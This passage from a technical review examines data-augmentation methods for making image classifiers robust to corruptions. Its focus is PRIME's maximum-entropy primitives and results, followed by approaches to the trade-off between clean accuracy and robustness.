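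Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, also tested the simpler idea of removing the information that corruptions damage. Using a low-pass filter to remove high frequencies from a ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 training images raised accuracy on corrupted images from 72.5% to 79.8%, but training on greyscale images lowered it to 66.2%. AugMix without its consistency loss reached 82.8%, and adding the low-pass filter raised this to 83.4%. Modas took this gain as a hint that AugMix's operations leave some corruptions uncovered, but 0.6 points is weak evidence.

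### The principle of maximum entropy

Any choice of training changes involves some guesswork about what corruptions will look like. The principle of maximum entropy is a way to limit the guessing. One writes down the few things one is prepared to assume, then chooses the distribution that assumes nothing else. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(μ) = −∫ μ(f) log μ(f) df,

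where μ(f) is the probability density of the transformation f.

For PRIME, the assumptions are how strong the transformations are on average and how smooth they are. Take a filter, which is a small grid of numbers w, and fix the average of its squared length ‖w‖². A program that always produced blurs could meet this condition, but it would assume that all corruptions are blurs. Maximising H under the condition gives

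log μ(w) = a − b‖w‖²,

where a and b are constants. This is a normal distribution in which all the entries are independent and equally spread out. The principle therefore leads to a simple recipe, in which the program draws each coefficient of a transformation independently from a normal distribution.

### The three primitives

#### The random filter

ω(x) = x ∗ (δ + w), with each entry of w drawn from N(0, σ²).

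The symbol ∗ means sliding the filter across the image, and δ is the filter that changes nothing, with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere. PRIME's filters are three by three pixels, so each has nine random numbers. Nine equal positive numbers blur a picture, and a positive centre with negative neighbours sharpens it. In an area of uniform brightness, the output is the original brightness times the sum of the nine numbers, so a filter can also change brightness and contrast.

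Modas and colleagues let σ go up to 4. At that strength the random entries usually outweigh the central 1, so the picture probably stays recognisable mainly because PRIME later blends it with the original.

#### The smooth random displacement

τ(x)(r) = x(r + d(r)), with d(r) = Σ βᵢⱼ sin(πi r₁) sin(πj r₂).

Each pixel at position r = (r₁, r₂) takes its colour from a nearby position, and d(r) determines how far away that is. Coordinates run from 0 to 1, so every sine is zero at the edges and the border of the picture stays in place. The sum covers all waves with i² + j² ≤ K², and each coefficient βᵢⱼ is drawn from N(0, σ²/(i² + j²)). Its standard deviation is 0.71σ for the broadest wave (i = j = 1) and 0.2σ for i = 3 and j = 4, so broad, gentle bends have the largest coefficients. The program limits σ so that no part of the picture folds over another.

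#### The random colour curve

γ(x) = x + Σ βₙ sin(πn x), with βₙ drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here x is a single colour value between 0 and 1, and n runs from 0 to K. If the only nonzero coefficient is 0.1, at n = 1, the mid-tones get brighter. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × sin(π/2) = 0.6. Black (0) and white (1) do not change because the sine is zero there. If the same coefficient is at n = 2 instead, 0.25 rises to 0.35 and 0.75 falls to 0.65.

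High values of n instead make an almost smooth sky grainy. At n = 100, the sine completes a cycle every 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness steps, so the values of two neighbouring pixels that look the same can shift in opposite directions. On ImageNet, PRIME uses 20 consecutive values of n between 0 and 500 and lets σ go up to 0.05. At full strength, a typical colour value changes by about 0.05 × √(20/2) ≈ 0.16. This is similar to fairly strong noise, except that pixels with exactly the same colour value still match afterwards.

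### The algorithm

For each training image x, the program does the following:

1. It starts three chains, each with a copy of x.
2. In each chain, it applies three operations in turn. Each operation is a filter, a displacement, a colour curve or no change, with equal probability. Its strength is random, between zero and a set maximum.
3. It clips the colour values to the valid range after each operation.
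4. It draws four weights from a Dirichlet distribution in which every set of non-negative weights that add up to 1 is equally likely.
5. It blends the original with the results of the three chains:

x̃ = λ₀x + λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃.

The original gets a quarter of the weight on average, and more than half of it one time in eight.

AugMix has much the same structure but uses different operations, such as rotation. A rotation has one setting, the angle, while a random filter has nine. Changing the order of the operations also changes the result, and blending produces images that no single chain could make, so three primitives can generate a wide range of changes.

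### Accuracy on corrupted images

Modas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The first four columns show accuracy on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-100-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 51.9% | 49.7% | 38.1% | 76.1% |
| AugMix | 88.6% | 64.9% | 60.7% | 48.3% | 77.5% |
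| DeepAugment | | | 67.7% | 52.6% | 76.7% |
| PRIME | 89.8% | 68.2% | 71.6% | 55.0% | 77.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | | | 73.1% | 58.1% | 75.8% |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | | | 74.9% | 59.9% | 75.5% |

The 38.1% for ordinary training on ImageNet-C may be a misprint, since the paper's more detailed results give 39.2% for the same network. PRIME lowered the mCE, which scales errors relative to AlexNet's, from 76.7 to 57.5. Adding DeepAugment, which distorts images with a perturbed network, lowered it to 51.3.

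On ImageNet-C, much of PRIME's lead comes from the noise corruptions. Its accuracy on the three noise types averages 61%, compared with 56% for DeepAugment and 40% for AugMix. The other twelve corruptions are much closer, with PRIME averaging 53.4%, DeepAugment 51.8% and AugMix 50.5%. PRIME does particularly well on low contrast, where accuracy rose from 39% to 58%, but does worse than AugMix on motion blur (48% against 54%) and zoom blur (46% against 49%). PRIME and DeepAugment are level on the mildest corruptions, but PRIME leads by 5.5 points on the most severe.

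The comparison is not quite even. On ImageNet-100, PRIME and AugMix used a consistency loss, which penalises different predictions for altered copies of an image, but DeepAugment did not. Without that loss, PRIME reached 68.8%, only 1.1 points above DeepAugment but still well ahead of AugMix, which reached 55.2% without it. On ImageNet, Modas and colleagues trained PRIME without the consistency loss, but they started from a pretrained network and fine-tuned it for 100 epochs.

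Training with PRIME on ImageNet-100 took 1.27 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.20 times for AugMix. Memory use increases more, to 2.5 times that of ordinary training according to Vaish and colleagues.

#### Re-estimating the normalization statistics

At test time, batch normalization uses channel means and standard deviations recorded during training. Corruptions shift these statistics, so Modas and colleagues also tried updating them with a few unlabelled images that had the corruption in question:

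ẑ = (N·z_s + n·z_t) / (N + n),

where z_s is the recorded mean or standard deviation, z_t is the value from n corrupted images, and N determines how much the old value counts. With n = 8 and N = 16, the corrupted images get a third of the weight.

| ImageNet-100-C accuracy | No update | 1 image | 8 images | 400 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.7% | 53.8% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| AugMix | 60.7% | 65.5% | 71.3% | 73.0% |
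| DeepAugment | 67.7% | 70.2% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| PRIME | 71.6% | 73.5% | 75.3% | 76.6% |

Eight images with the same corruption add 3.7 points to PRIME and more than 12 to ordinary training. The two remedies therefore overlap, and part of PRIME's benefit must come from tolerating shifted statistics. A single corrupted image adds 1.9 points to PRIME, but the larger gains require several images with the same corruption.

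### What each primitive contributes

To see which primitives matter, Modas and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-100 with every combination of them, without the consistency loss.

| Primitives | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 27.3% | 48.6% | 54.8% | 62.6% | 88.0% |
| Filter | 64.1% | 60.7% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 72.9% | 87.3% |
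| Displacement | 53.8% | 30.1% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 87.0% |
| Colour | 59.9% | 67.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 67.1% | 86.9% |
| Displacement and colour | 63.3% | 74.7% | 57.4% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 86.2% |
| Filter and displacement | 64.5% | 58.5% | 57.3% | 66.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% |
| Filter and colour | 67.5% | 77.2% | 55.7% | 65.3% | 74.2% | 87.1% |
| All three | 68.8% | 78.8% | 58.3% | 66.0% | 74.8% | 87.1% |

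The filter matters most, providing three quarters of the total gain on its own. Removing it reduces the gain by 5.5 points, while removing the colour curve reduces it by 4.3 points, nearly all on noise. On the other twelve corruptions, adding the colour curve to the other two primitives gains less than half a point, so in practice it works largely as a substitute for training on noise.

Removing the displacement worsens the result by only 1.3 points, although Modas and colleagues call all three primitives essential. The displacement mainly helps with blur, probably because blending an image with a slightly shifted copy smears its edges.

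### Why mix with the original?

Blending a transformed image with the original keeps it close to the original and can also bring it closer to real corruptions. In examples from Modas and colleagues, a filtered image blended with the original looks like fog or frost, and a warped one looks like zoom blur. In the features of a separate pretrained network, blending reduced the average distance from each test corruption to the nearest PRIME image by about a quarter. This is indirect evidence that blending helps, since the paper does not report accuracy without it.

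Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a theoretical reason to stay close to the original. A small change δ in the input usually has the same effect on the output as some small change Δ in the parameters:

f(X + δ; θ) = f(X; θ + Δ).

If training keeps the loss low for every small change δ to each image, it also keeps the loss low for a range of parameter values around θ. This is called a flat minimum, and Yoo and Yoon derive a tighter bound on the error under distribution shift for flatter minima. The argument holds only if the augmented images cover every direction around the original, at all distances up to some radius.

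In their tests, augmentations that produce many images close to the original improved robustness most consistently. On CIFAR-100, AugMix produces many such images, while DeepAugment produces almost none. They did not test PRIME. It can produce near-copies because its transformation strengths can be as low as zero. Its mixing weights alone rarely produce them, since the original gets more than 90% of the weight in only one in a thousand draws. The theory is also weaker than it sounds, because it proves only that the sharpest solution with augmentation is no sharper than the sharpest one without it.

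### Strength and clean accuracy

In another experiment, Modas and colleagues multiplied all of PRIME's strengths by a factor α and trained a new ResNet-18 for each value. They used 100 values between 0.001 and 100 on CIFAR-10, and 20 values between 0.01 and 100 on ImageNet-100. To save time, they trained for only 30 epochs and left out the consistency loss.

With PRIME, accuracy on corrupted images was highest at a strength of about α = 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and α = 1 on ImageNet-100. Raising α towards these values increased accuracy on corrupted images but reduced clean accuracy, and raising it further slightly reduced both. Developers can therefore trade some robustness for clean accuracy by lowering α.

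### Augmenting in advance

PRIME normally creates new images throughout training. Modas and colleagues also tried adding k altered copies of each image to the training set before training, and reduced the number of epochs proportionally to keep the total amount of training the same.

Even one copy brought accuracy on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images to 65%. Four copies brought it to 67.2%, compared with 68.8% for new images throughout training. On CIFAR-10, four copies gave 88.8%, compared with 89.3% for new images. Most of the benefit evidently does not depend on endless new variations. Making copies in advance is useful when the processor preparing the images is the bottleneck, but four copies of each ImageNet picture would take a lot of storage.

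### How principled is the method?

Yucel and colleagues, who developed HybridAugment++, object that PRIME needs different settings for each dataset, chosen by hand, and that its augmented images look like the test corruptions.

The first two objections are correct. Modas and colleagues chose the strengths by looking at altered pictures and picking the strongest distortion that left the content recognisable. The colour curve has a maximum strength of 0.01 and K = 10 on CIFAR, compared with 0.05 and K = 500 on ImageNet. Maximum entropy determines the shape of each distribution but not its strength, its smoothness or the choice of primitives. Modas and colleagues also departed from the theory in places, for example by giving all the waves in the colour curve the same spread, because curves with weaker high frequencies were almost imperceptible.

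In the strength experiment on CIFAR-10, the strengths chosen by eye were about five times the best value, but accuracy was only slightly below its peak. PRIME therefore does not seem to need careful tuning, and those strengths were clearly not fitted to the CIFAR-10-C scores.

The claim that the method is principled is harder to defend. A direct test of maximum entropy would keep the same primitives and replace their normal distributions with others of equal strength. The published ablations vary the primitives and the strength instead, so they support the choice of filters, warps and colour curves much better than they support the use of maximum entropy.

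Whether the resemblance to the test corruptions is a fault depends on how one reads the benchmark's rules. Modas and colleagues left out added noise because the benchmark discourages it, and they present the resemblance as the reason PRIME works. Yucel and colleagues suspect an accidental breach of the rule against training on test corruptions. The smooth displacement is very similar to elastic distortion, one of the 15 types, though it contributes little to the average. Noise is the larger concern, because the colour curve raises accuracy on noise by 20 points and does almost nothing for other corruptions, as training on noise might. The filter is the least open to this objection, because it improves accuracy in all four groups of corruptions.

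### Later tests and extensions

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) singles out PRIME among augmentation methods for its low errors on ImageNet-C, using figures collected from the original papers. In an independent test, Vaish and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with PRIME. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 10 points, but its clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points. In the original experiment, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by about 16 points and clean accuracy rose slightly. Starting from a pretrained network therefore seems to matter, as Rusak and colleagues had found for noise training. On CIFAR-10-C, Vaish and colleagues obtained the same 89.8% accuracy as the original paper. PRIME also raised the ImageNet-C accuracy of their compact convolutional transformer from 43.9% to 54.1%.

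HybridAugment++ does better than PRIME on small images. Yucel and colleagues report that, with a ResNet-18, its error is 8.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 29.9% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 10.2% and 31.8% for PRIME. PRIME does much better than HybridAugment++ on ImageNet-C.

Lee and colleagues added PRIME's colour curve to VIPAug. This lowered VIPAug's mCE on ImageNet-100 by about two points, almost to PRIME's level.

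In *PushPull-Net*, Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024) combine PRIME with a change to the network's first layer. They pair each filter with a second one that responds to the same pattern with light and dark reversed, and subtract the second response from the first. In areas without the pattern, the two responses roughly cancel, which suppresses noise. They report a record mCE of 49.95% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but they define mCE as the plain average error, without dividing by AlexNet's. The original PRIME network does better on that scale, at 45.0%. Bennabhaktula and colleagues trained for only 20 epochs, so the comparison does not show that their new layer is harmful.

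Modas also adapted PRIME to judging from a photograph how full a cup or glass is. The dataset has about 10,000 pictures of only eight containers, and the test containers were not in the training set. Modas weakened the colour changes and made the displacements smoother and stronger so that they could change a glass's shape. On three splits of the containers, PRIME's accuracy was 86.7%, 75.7% and 84.2%, compared with 81.0%, 73.3% and 88.2% from fine-tuning an adversarially trained ImageNet network. PRIME did better on two of the three splits without pretraining, although Modas chose some of its settings on the same containers used for the comparison. The best settings gave the altered image at least three quarters of the weight on average when mixing it with the original, so staying close to the original apparently matters less when the objects themselves have unfamiliar shapes.

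## How much clean accuracy do these methods cost, and what reduces the cost?

Most images that a classifier sees in use are probably not corrupted, so even a small loss of clean accuracy can outweigh a large gain on corrupted images. The table gives the changes in clean and corrupted accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percentage points relative to ordinary training in the same paper. For DSU, the change on corrupted images is in mCE, where lower is better. The gains from Modas and colleagues are relative to the 38.1% that their main results report for ordinary training. Their detailed results report 39.2%, which would make the gains 1.1 points smaller.

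| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, every image (Yin and colleagues) | −2.0 | +6.5 |
| Gaussian noise, half the images (Rusak and colleagues) | −0.2 | +10.2 |
| Adversarial noise training (Rusak and colleagues) | −0.1 | +11.9 |
| Stylized and ordinary images (Rusak and colleagues) | −1.5 | +6.0 |
| Style statistics, DSU (Li and colleagues) | +0.4 | mCE −2.8 |
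| DeepAugment (Modas and colleagues) | +0.6 | +14.5 |
| APR-SP (Vaish and colleagues) | −3.7 | +3.7 |
| AFA (Vaish and colleagues) | +0.9 | +7.0 |
| PRIME, fine-tuned (Modas and colleagues) | +0.9 | +16.9 |
| PRIME, from scratch (Vaish and colleagues) | −3.5 | +10.0 |

If a share q of the images in use are corrupted, overall accuracy changes by

(1 − q) · C + q · R,

where C is the change on clean images and R the change on corrupted ones. Noise on every image breaks even at q = 2.0 / (2.0 + 6.5), so it pays only if more than about 24% of the images are corrupted. For noise on half the images, the figure is 2%. Both figures assume corruptions like those in the benchmark, and many real ones are milder.

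### The same method can cost a lot or nothing

Training with noise on every image lowered the clean accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 74.3%. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) used the same network design with their own choice of noise level and reported a drop of only 0.8 points in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network, kept half of each batch clean, and reported a drop of 0.2 points.

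PRIME's effect on clean accuracy varies even more. In Modas and colleagues' experiments, PRIME lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.9% on ImageNet-100 but raised it from 76.1% to 77.0% on ImageNet. The consistency loss, which they used only on ImageNet-100, accounts for more than half of the 2.1-point drop there, since PRIME reached 87.1% without it. The ImageNet network also had the advantage of starting from pretrained weights.

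### Why clean accuracy falls

#### Useful detail goes unused

Fine detail helps a network recognise clean photographs, and noise training discourages its use. Yin and colleagues measured how much this detail helps by training and testing an ImageNet network on low-pass filtered images, which reduced clean accuracy from 76.2% to 70.8%. Noise training reduced clean accuracy by much less, so the noise-trained network must still use some of the detail that the filter removes.

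#### Strong changes can destroy the label

An augmented image keeps its label even when the object in it is no longer recognisable. The network can then lower its loss on that image only by memorising it or by becoming less confident, and neither improves accuracy on clean images. Stylization removes some of the information about the class, since Geirhos and colleagues' ResNet-50 did much worse when they trained and tested it on stylized images than on ordinary ones. In PRIME's strength experiment, accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell once the augmentations passed a certain strength.

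The loss of clean accuracy evidently depends on the kind of change an augmentation makes, as well as on how far it moves images from ordinary photographs. Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, tested a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network on augmented images, and its accuracy fell by about 25 points with both Gaussian noise (σ = 0.2) and RandAugment. Yet training with RandAugment gave a clean accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 93.2% for training with the noise.

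#### Limited capacity

A network has a fixed number of filters, and filters used for noisy images may be of little use for clean ones. If so, larger networks should lose less clean accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. In Lopes and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 trained with noise lost 0.8 points and a ResNet-200 lost nothing, but they chose the noise level separately for each network. With stronger noise, the ResNet-200 lost half a point. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet lost 2.1 points and a network with higher capacity lost 2.2.

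#### Batch normalization

A batch normalization layer rescales each channel using statistics from the whole batch, so clean and augmented images affect each other's values. During training it computes

BN(z) = γ · (z − μ) / s + β,

where μ and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 on noisy ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 3 and the variance is (1 + 9)/2 + 1 = 6, which gives a standard deviation of 2.45. After normalization, the clean values have a mean of −0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.41, instead of 0 and 1. Later layers can adapt to this, but the normalization layer still has to use the same γ and β for both kinds of image.

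### Noise in one patch of the picture

Patch Gaussian, the method of Lopes and colleagues, combines noise training with Cutout, an augmentation that covers a random square of each image with a uniform colour. Cutout tends to raise clean accuracy but does little for robustness, while noise does the reverse. For each training image, the program

1. picks a random point in the image as the centre of a square of W by W pixels;
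2. draws a noise level σ between 0 and a set maximum;
3. adds Gaussian noise inside the square and clips the result to the valid range.

With a very large W, this is ordinary noise training. With a very large σ, it resembles Cutout, because the noise wipes out everything inside the square. The best settings on CIFAR-10 were W of about 25 and σ of up to 1. The square often extends past the edge of the picture, so it covers only about 40% of a 32-by-32-pixel image on average, and the network can learn from intact detail in the rest.

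| Training (Lopes and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C mCE | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 100 | 76.4% | 75.3 |
| Cutout | 97.0% | 100.2 | 76.2% | 75.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.1% | 88.7 | 75.6% | 73.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 79.7 | 76.0% | 71.4 |

The experiments used a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The mCE is relative to the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and to AlexNet on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian improved both clean accuracy and mCE. It also helped with corruptions other than noise, as the mCE without the noise types fell to 85.8, compared with 99.5 for training with plain noise.

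On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy. A ResNet-200 lost none (78.7% against 78.6%), and its mCE fell from 67.5 to 60.4. The clean figures may be slightly too high, because Lopes and colleagues chose the settings most robust to noise among those that reached a minimum accuracy on the clean test images.

Patch Gaussian also worked on top of AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture of image operations. It raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 77.0% to 77.3% and lowered its mCE from 67.4 to 65.6. But keeping half the images clean seems to work at least as well on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by about 13 points that way, compared with 4 for Patch Gaussian, and lost less clean accuracy. They started from a pretrained network, which probably helped.

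### Separate normalization for strongly augmented images

AFA gives the network a second, auxiliary set of batch normalization layers for its striped images. Merchant and colleagues studied the same design with other augmentations. Each training step creates a weakly augmented and a strongly augmented version of the batch. The weak version goes through the main normalization layers and the strong version through the auxiliary ones. At test time, the network uses only the main normalization layers.

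Training the main layers on completely unaltered images lowered a small Wide ResNet's CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.6 points compared with RandAugment alone, even though those images are closest to the test images. Merchant and colleagues suspect overfitting, because half of the training then repeats exactly the same pictures. Flipping and cropping the images removed the loss, and adding Cutout gave the best result, a gain of 0.5 points.

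Clean accuracy rose most with Gaussian noise, from 93.2% to 95.2%, when the noise was used in the auxiliary branch and Cutout in the main one. This was slightly above the 94.9% for Cutout alone. Accuracy rose from 94.7% to 95.2% with adversarial noise and from 94.8% to 95.7% with AugMix. On ImageNet, the split raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with RandAugment from 77.6% to 77.9%.

Most of this benefit comes from the weakly augmented images rather than the separate layers. When Merchant and colleagues added such images to RandAugment but kept one set of normalization layers, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 95.8% to 96.1%. Using separate means and standard deviations added nothing, but also using separate values of γ and β raised accuracy to 96.3%. The mismatch in the statistics therefore seems to do little harm in itself. They ran this breakdown only for RandAugment, so the balance could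 differ for noise.

The split also has a cost in robustness. The main layers never process strongly augmented images, and the network's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 15.9% to 19.1%. On ImageNet-C the mCE improved slightly, from 70.8 to 69.2. Merchant and colleagues found that they could recover the lost robustness by running each test image through both sets of layers and averaging the predictions:

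p = (1 − λ) · p_main + λ · p_aux, with λ = 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, this kept the gain in clean accuracy without losing robustness. On ImageNet, it added 0.2 points of clean accuracy and lowered the mCE by 2.4. But it doubles the computation for every prediction.

### Two networks for two kinds of corruption

If protection against noise and blur conflicts with protection against fog and low contrast, one can train a separate network for each. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* does this with a method called RoHL. Both networks start from AugMix training. Fine-tuning with Gaussian noise and blur then specializes one for high-frequency corruptions, and fine-tuning with contrast changes specializes the other for low-frequency ones. At test time, RoHL averages their predictions.

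The high-frequency expert also trains with a penalty on the total variation of its first layer's output, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring values:

TV(x) = Σ ( |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| ).

The penalty discourages first-layer filters that respond erratically to fine detail. Used alone, it lowered average error on corrupted ImageNet-100 images from 40.9% to 35.9% but raised clean error from 11.8% to 14.8%. Because the penalty leaves the training images unchanged, the rise in clean error is further evidence that fine detail is useful.

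| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 (frequency-biased models) | Clean error | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 11.8% | 40.9% |
| High-frequency expert | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| Low-frequency expert | 11.8% | 39.1% |
| Both experts | 11.7% | 25.9% |
| Two AugMix networks | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Two AugMix networks with noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |

The pair of experts has a slightly lower clean error than either expert alone, even though one of them is much worse than an ordinary AugMix network. Averaging any two networks usually helps, so the fairest comparison is with the pair in the last row. Compared with that pair, specialisation lowered the error on corrupted images by 3.1 points but raised clean error by 0.7 points. Most of the protection for clean accuracy comes from having two networks.

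Contrast changes did not reduce clean accuracy. They also reduced errors on fog, frost and brightness, whereas Yin and colleagues' low-frequency fog noise made a network worse on fog. The difference is probably because the noise, unlike a contrast change, does not keep the picture's structure.

RoHL, starting from DeepAugment and AugMix together, beat ordinary training on both clean error and mCE with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It had a clean error of 22.7% and an mCE of 47.9, compared with 23.9% and 76.7 for ordinary training and 24.0% and 51.9 for a pair of identically trained DeepAugment and AugMix networks. But RoHL trains on Gaussian noise and contrast changes, which are both among the 15 test corruptions, so some of its gain in mCE must come from this overlap. The ImageNet comparison doesn't include a pair of networks trained on all three extra augmentations to control for this.

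### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

Wiemann and colleagues separate clean and noisy images in time. Their network trains on clean images for P epochs, then on noisy ones for L epochs, and repeats the cycle. Epoch t, counted from zero, is noisy if

t mod (P + L) ≥ P.

In their main experiments P is 5 and L is 1, so one noisy epoch follows every five clean ones. They suggest that the noisy epochs push the network out of narrow minima of the loss, where small changes to the weights cause many errors, and that the clean epochs stop it from forgetting useful detail.

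#### Scaling the noisy updates

Late in training, the gradient on clean images is small because the network already fits them well. A sudden switch to noisy images makes it much larger, and a few large steps could undo much of the earlier training. Wiemann and colleagues therefore multiply each noisy update by

p = f · (average gradient length in the last clean epoch) / (length of the current noisy gradient).

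With f = 0.4, every noisy step is 40% as long as a typical clean step at the same learning rate. If clean gradients have averaged 2 in length and a noisy gradient has a length of 10, its scaling factor is 0.4 × 2/10 = 0.08. The scaling adds almost no computation and doesn't lengthen training.

#### Lower error on clean images too

Impulse noise lowered a ResNet-50's clean error on ImageNet from 25.8% to 25.1%, and Gaussian noise lowered a vision transformer's from 20.1% to 19.5%. mCE also fell in both cases. Adding impulse noise to AugMix lowered the ResNet-50's clean error by a further 0.5 points, and adding either type of noise lowered the transformer's by a further 0.3. These are averages over five runs, with standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points.

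The effect on clean error depends on the type of noise. When the transformer also trained with Cutout, impulse noise raised its clean error from 19.9% to 20.3%, while Gaussian noise lowered it to 19.2%.

The improvement for the ResNet-50 is less impressive than it looks. A standard pretrained ResNet-50 has a clean error of about 24%, so Wiemann and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning seems to have raised the network's error. Interleaved noise may have prevented part of that increase without improving on the original network.

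#### The trade-off that remains

Wiemann and colleagues varied f with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. A higher f gives the noisy epochs more influence.

| Scaling (Wiemann and colleagues) | Gaussian: clean error | Gaussian: mCE | Impulse: clean error | Impulse: mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 25.7% | 52.6 | 25.7% | 52.6 |
| f = 0.4 | 24.9% | 47.5 | 24.9% | 49.3 |
| f = 0.8 | 25.4% | 44.9 | 25.1% | 48.9 |
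| f = 1.0 | 25.6% | 45.1 | 25.0% | 48.4 |
| f = 2.0 | 26.9% | 43.5 | 25.3% | 47.7 |
| No scaling | 27.6% | 43.1 | 26.0% | 47.2 |

Training without scaling gives the lowest mCE but the highest clean error. With Gaussian noise, removing the scaling lowers mCE by 4.4 points and raises clean error by 2.7. Every setting up to f = 1 still has lower mCE and lower clean error than ordinary training, so developers have to give up clean accuracy only if they want the last few points of robustness.

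Making noisy epochs more frequent has a similar effect. With Gaussian noise in every second epoch, the mCE fell to 42.3 but clean error rose to 28.3%. With noise in every epoch, clean error reached 43.4%, and the mCE, at 50.7, was barely better than with no noise. Noise strong enough to help when used in some epochs can therefore greatly reduce accuracy when the network never trains on clean images.

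Wiemann and colleagues also compared their interleaved schedule with six others, including clean images first, noisy images first and noise that gradually fades. The interleaved schedule had the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy test images. None of the others mixed clean and noisy images within a batch, as Rusak and colleagues do, so it is unclear whether alternating by epoch has any advantage over that simpler method.

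### Suppress and Diversify: replacing fragile filters

Yang and colleagues propose a method that edits the network's early filters instead of adding altered images to its training. Suppress and Diversify looks for filters whose output changes little when a corruption h changes the image x. The measure is

D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖,

where z is a filter's output for the clean image and ẑ its output for the corrupted one. In a pretrained ResNet-18, Yang and colleagues kept either the more stable or the less stable half of the first-stage filters and set the rest to zero. Accuracy fell less under corruption when they kept the stable half.

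The method runs during the first five epochs of training. After each epoch, the program compares the first-stage outputs for clean and corrupted copies of a few images and stores the most stable set of filters so far. It then keeps the better half of that set and replaces the rest with altered copies, made by shuffling a filter's input channels and flipping or transposing its weights. Training then continues normally. The extra steps take about 0.01% of the time of an ordinary epoch.

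This usually lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet, but not for every network:

| Network (Yang and colleagues) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% → 74.5% | 76.7 → 72.4 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2% → 74.9% | 72.8 → 68.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% → 79.5% | 66.5 → 61.5 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.3% → 76.3% | 71.7 → 68.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 84.0% → 82.9% | 53.6 → 50.7 |
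| MobileNetV2 | 71.4% → 71.6% | 86.2 → 84.9 |
| VGG19 | 73.9% → 75.9% | 81.6 → 79.7 |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a consistent trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and suggest that filters that are stable under corruption may displace features useful for clean images. Limited capacity does not explain the pattern well, because clean accuracy rose slightly for the small MobileNetV2 and fell most for the much larger Wide ResNet. It also rose for four compact networks on ImageNet-100, including a small vision transformer (84.5% to 86.3%), but their gains in robustness were small.

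To recover the lost accuracy, Yang and colleagues keep an ordinary network alongside the altered one and choose between them for each image. If the length of the first layer's output is below 0.5, they treat the image as clean and use the ordinary network. This brought the ResNet-50 back to 75.6% and the Wide ResNet to 78.3%. They report only clean accuracy for this combination, which does not show that the choice works, because sending every image to the ordinary network would do just as well on clean images and would lose all of the robustness.

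## Do the gains hold on changes the augmentations were not designed for?

An augmentation can resemble a test corruption without being the same operation. PRIME's colour curve, for example, resembles noise. If augmentations help mainly because of this resemblance, their ImageNet-C scores overstate how well they would handle other changes.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) first trained CIFAR-10 networks with one basic operation at a time. They blended several altered copies of each image, as AugMix does, and tested the networks on motion blur. Geometric operations helped a lot, but colour operations did not. No network had trained on motion blur, but a blend of slightly shifted copies looks much like it.

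### Measuring the resemblance

To compare transformations, Mintun and colleagues use the last hidden layer of a network with ordinary training. If h(X) is that layer's output for image X, they describe a transformation t by its average effect on the output:

f(t) = E[ h(t(X)) − h(X) ].

The Minimal Sample Distance (MSD) between an augmentation and a corruption is then

MSD = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖,

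where A is a set of 100,000 transformations drawn from the augmentation, and E[f(c)] is the average effect of the corruption.

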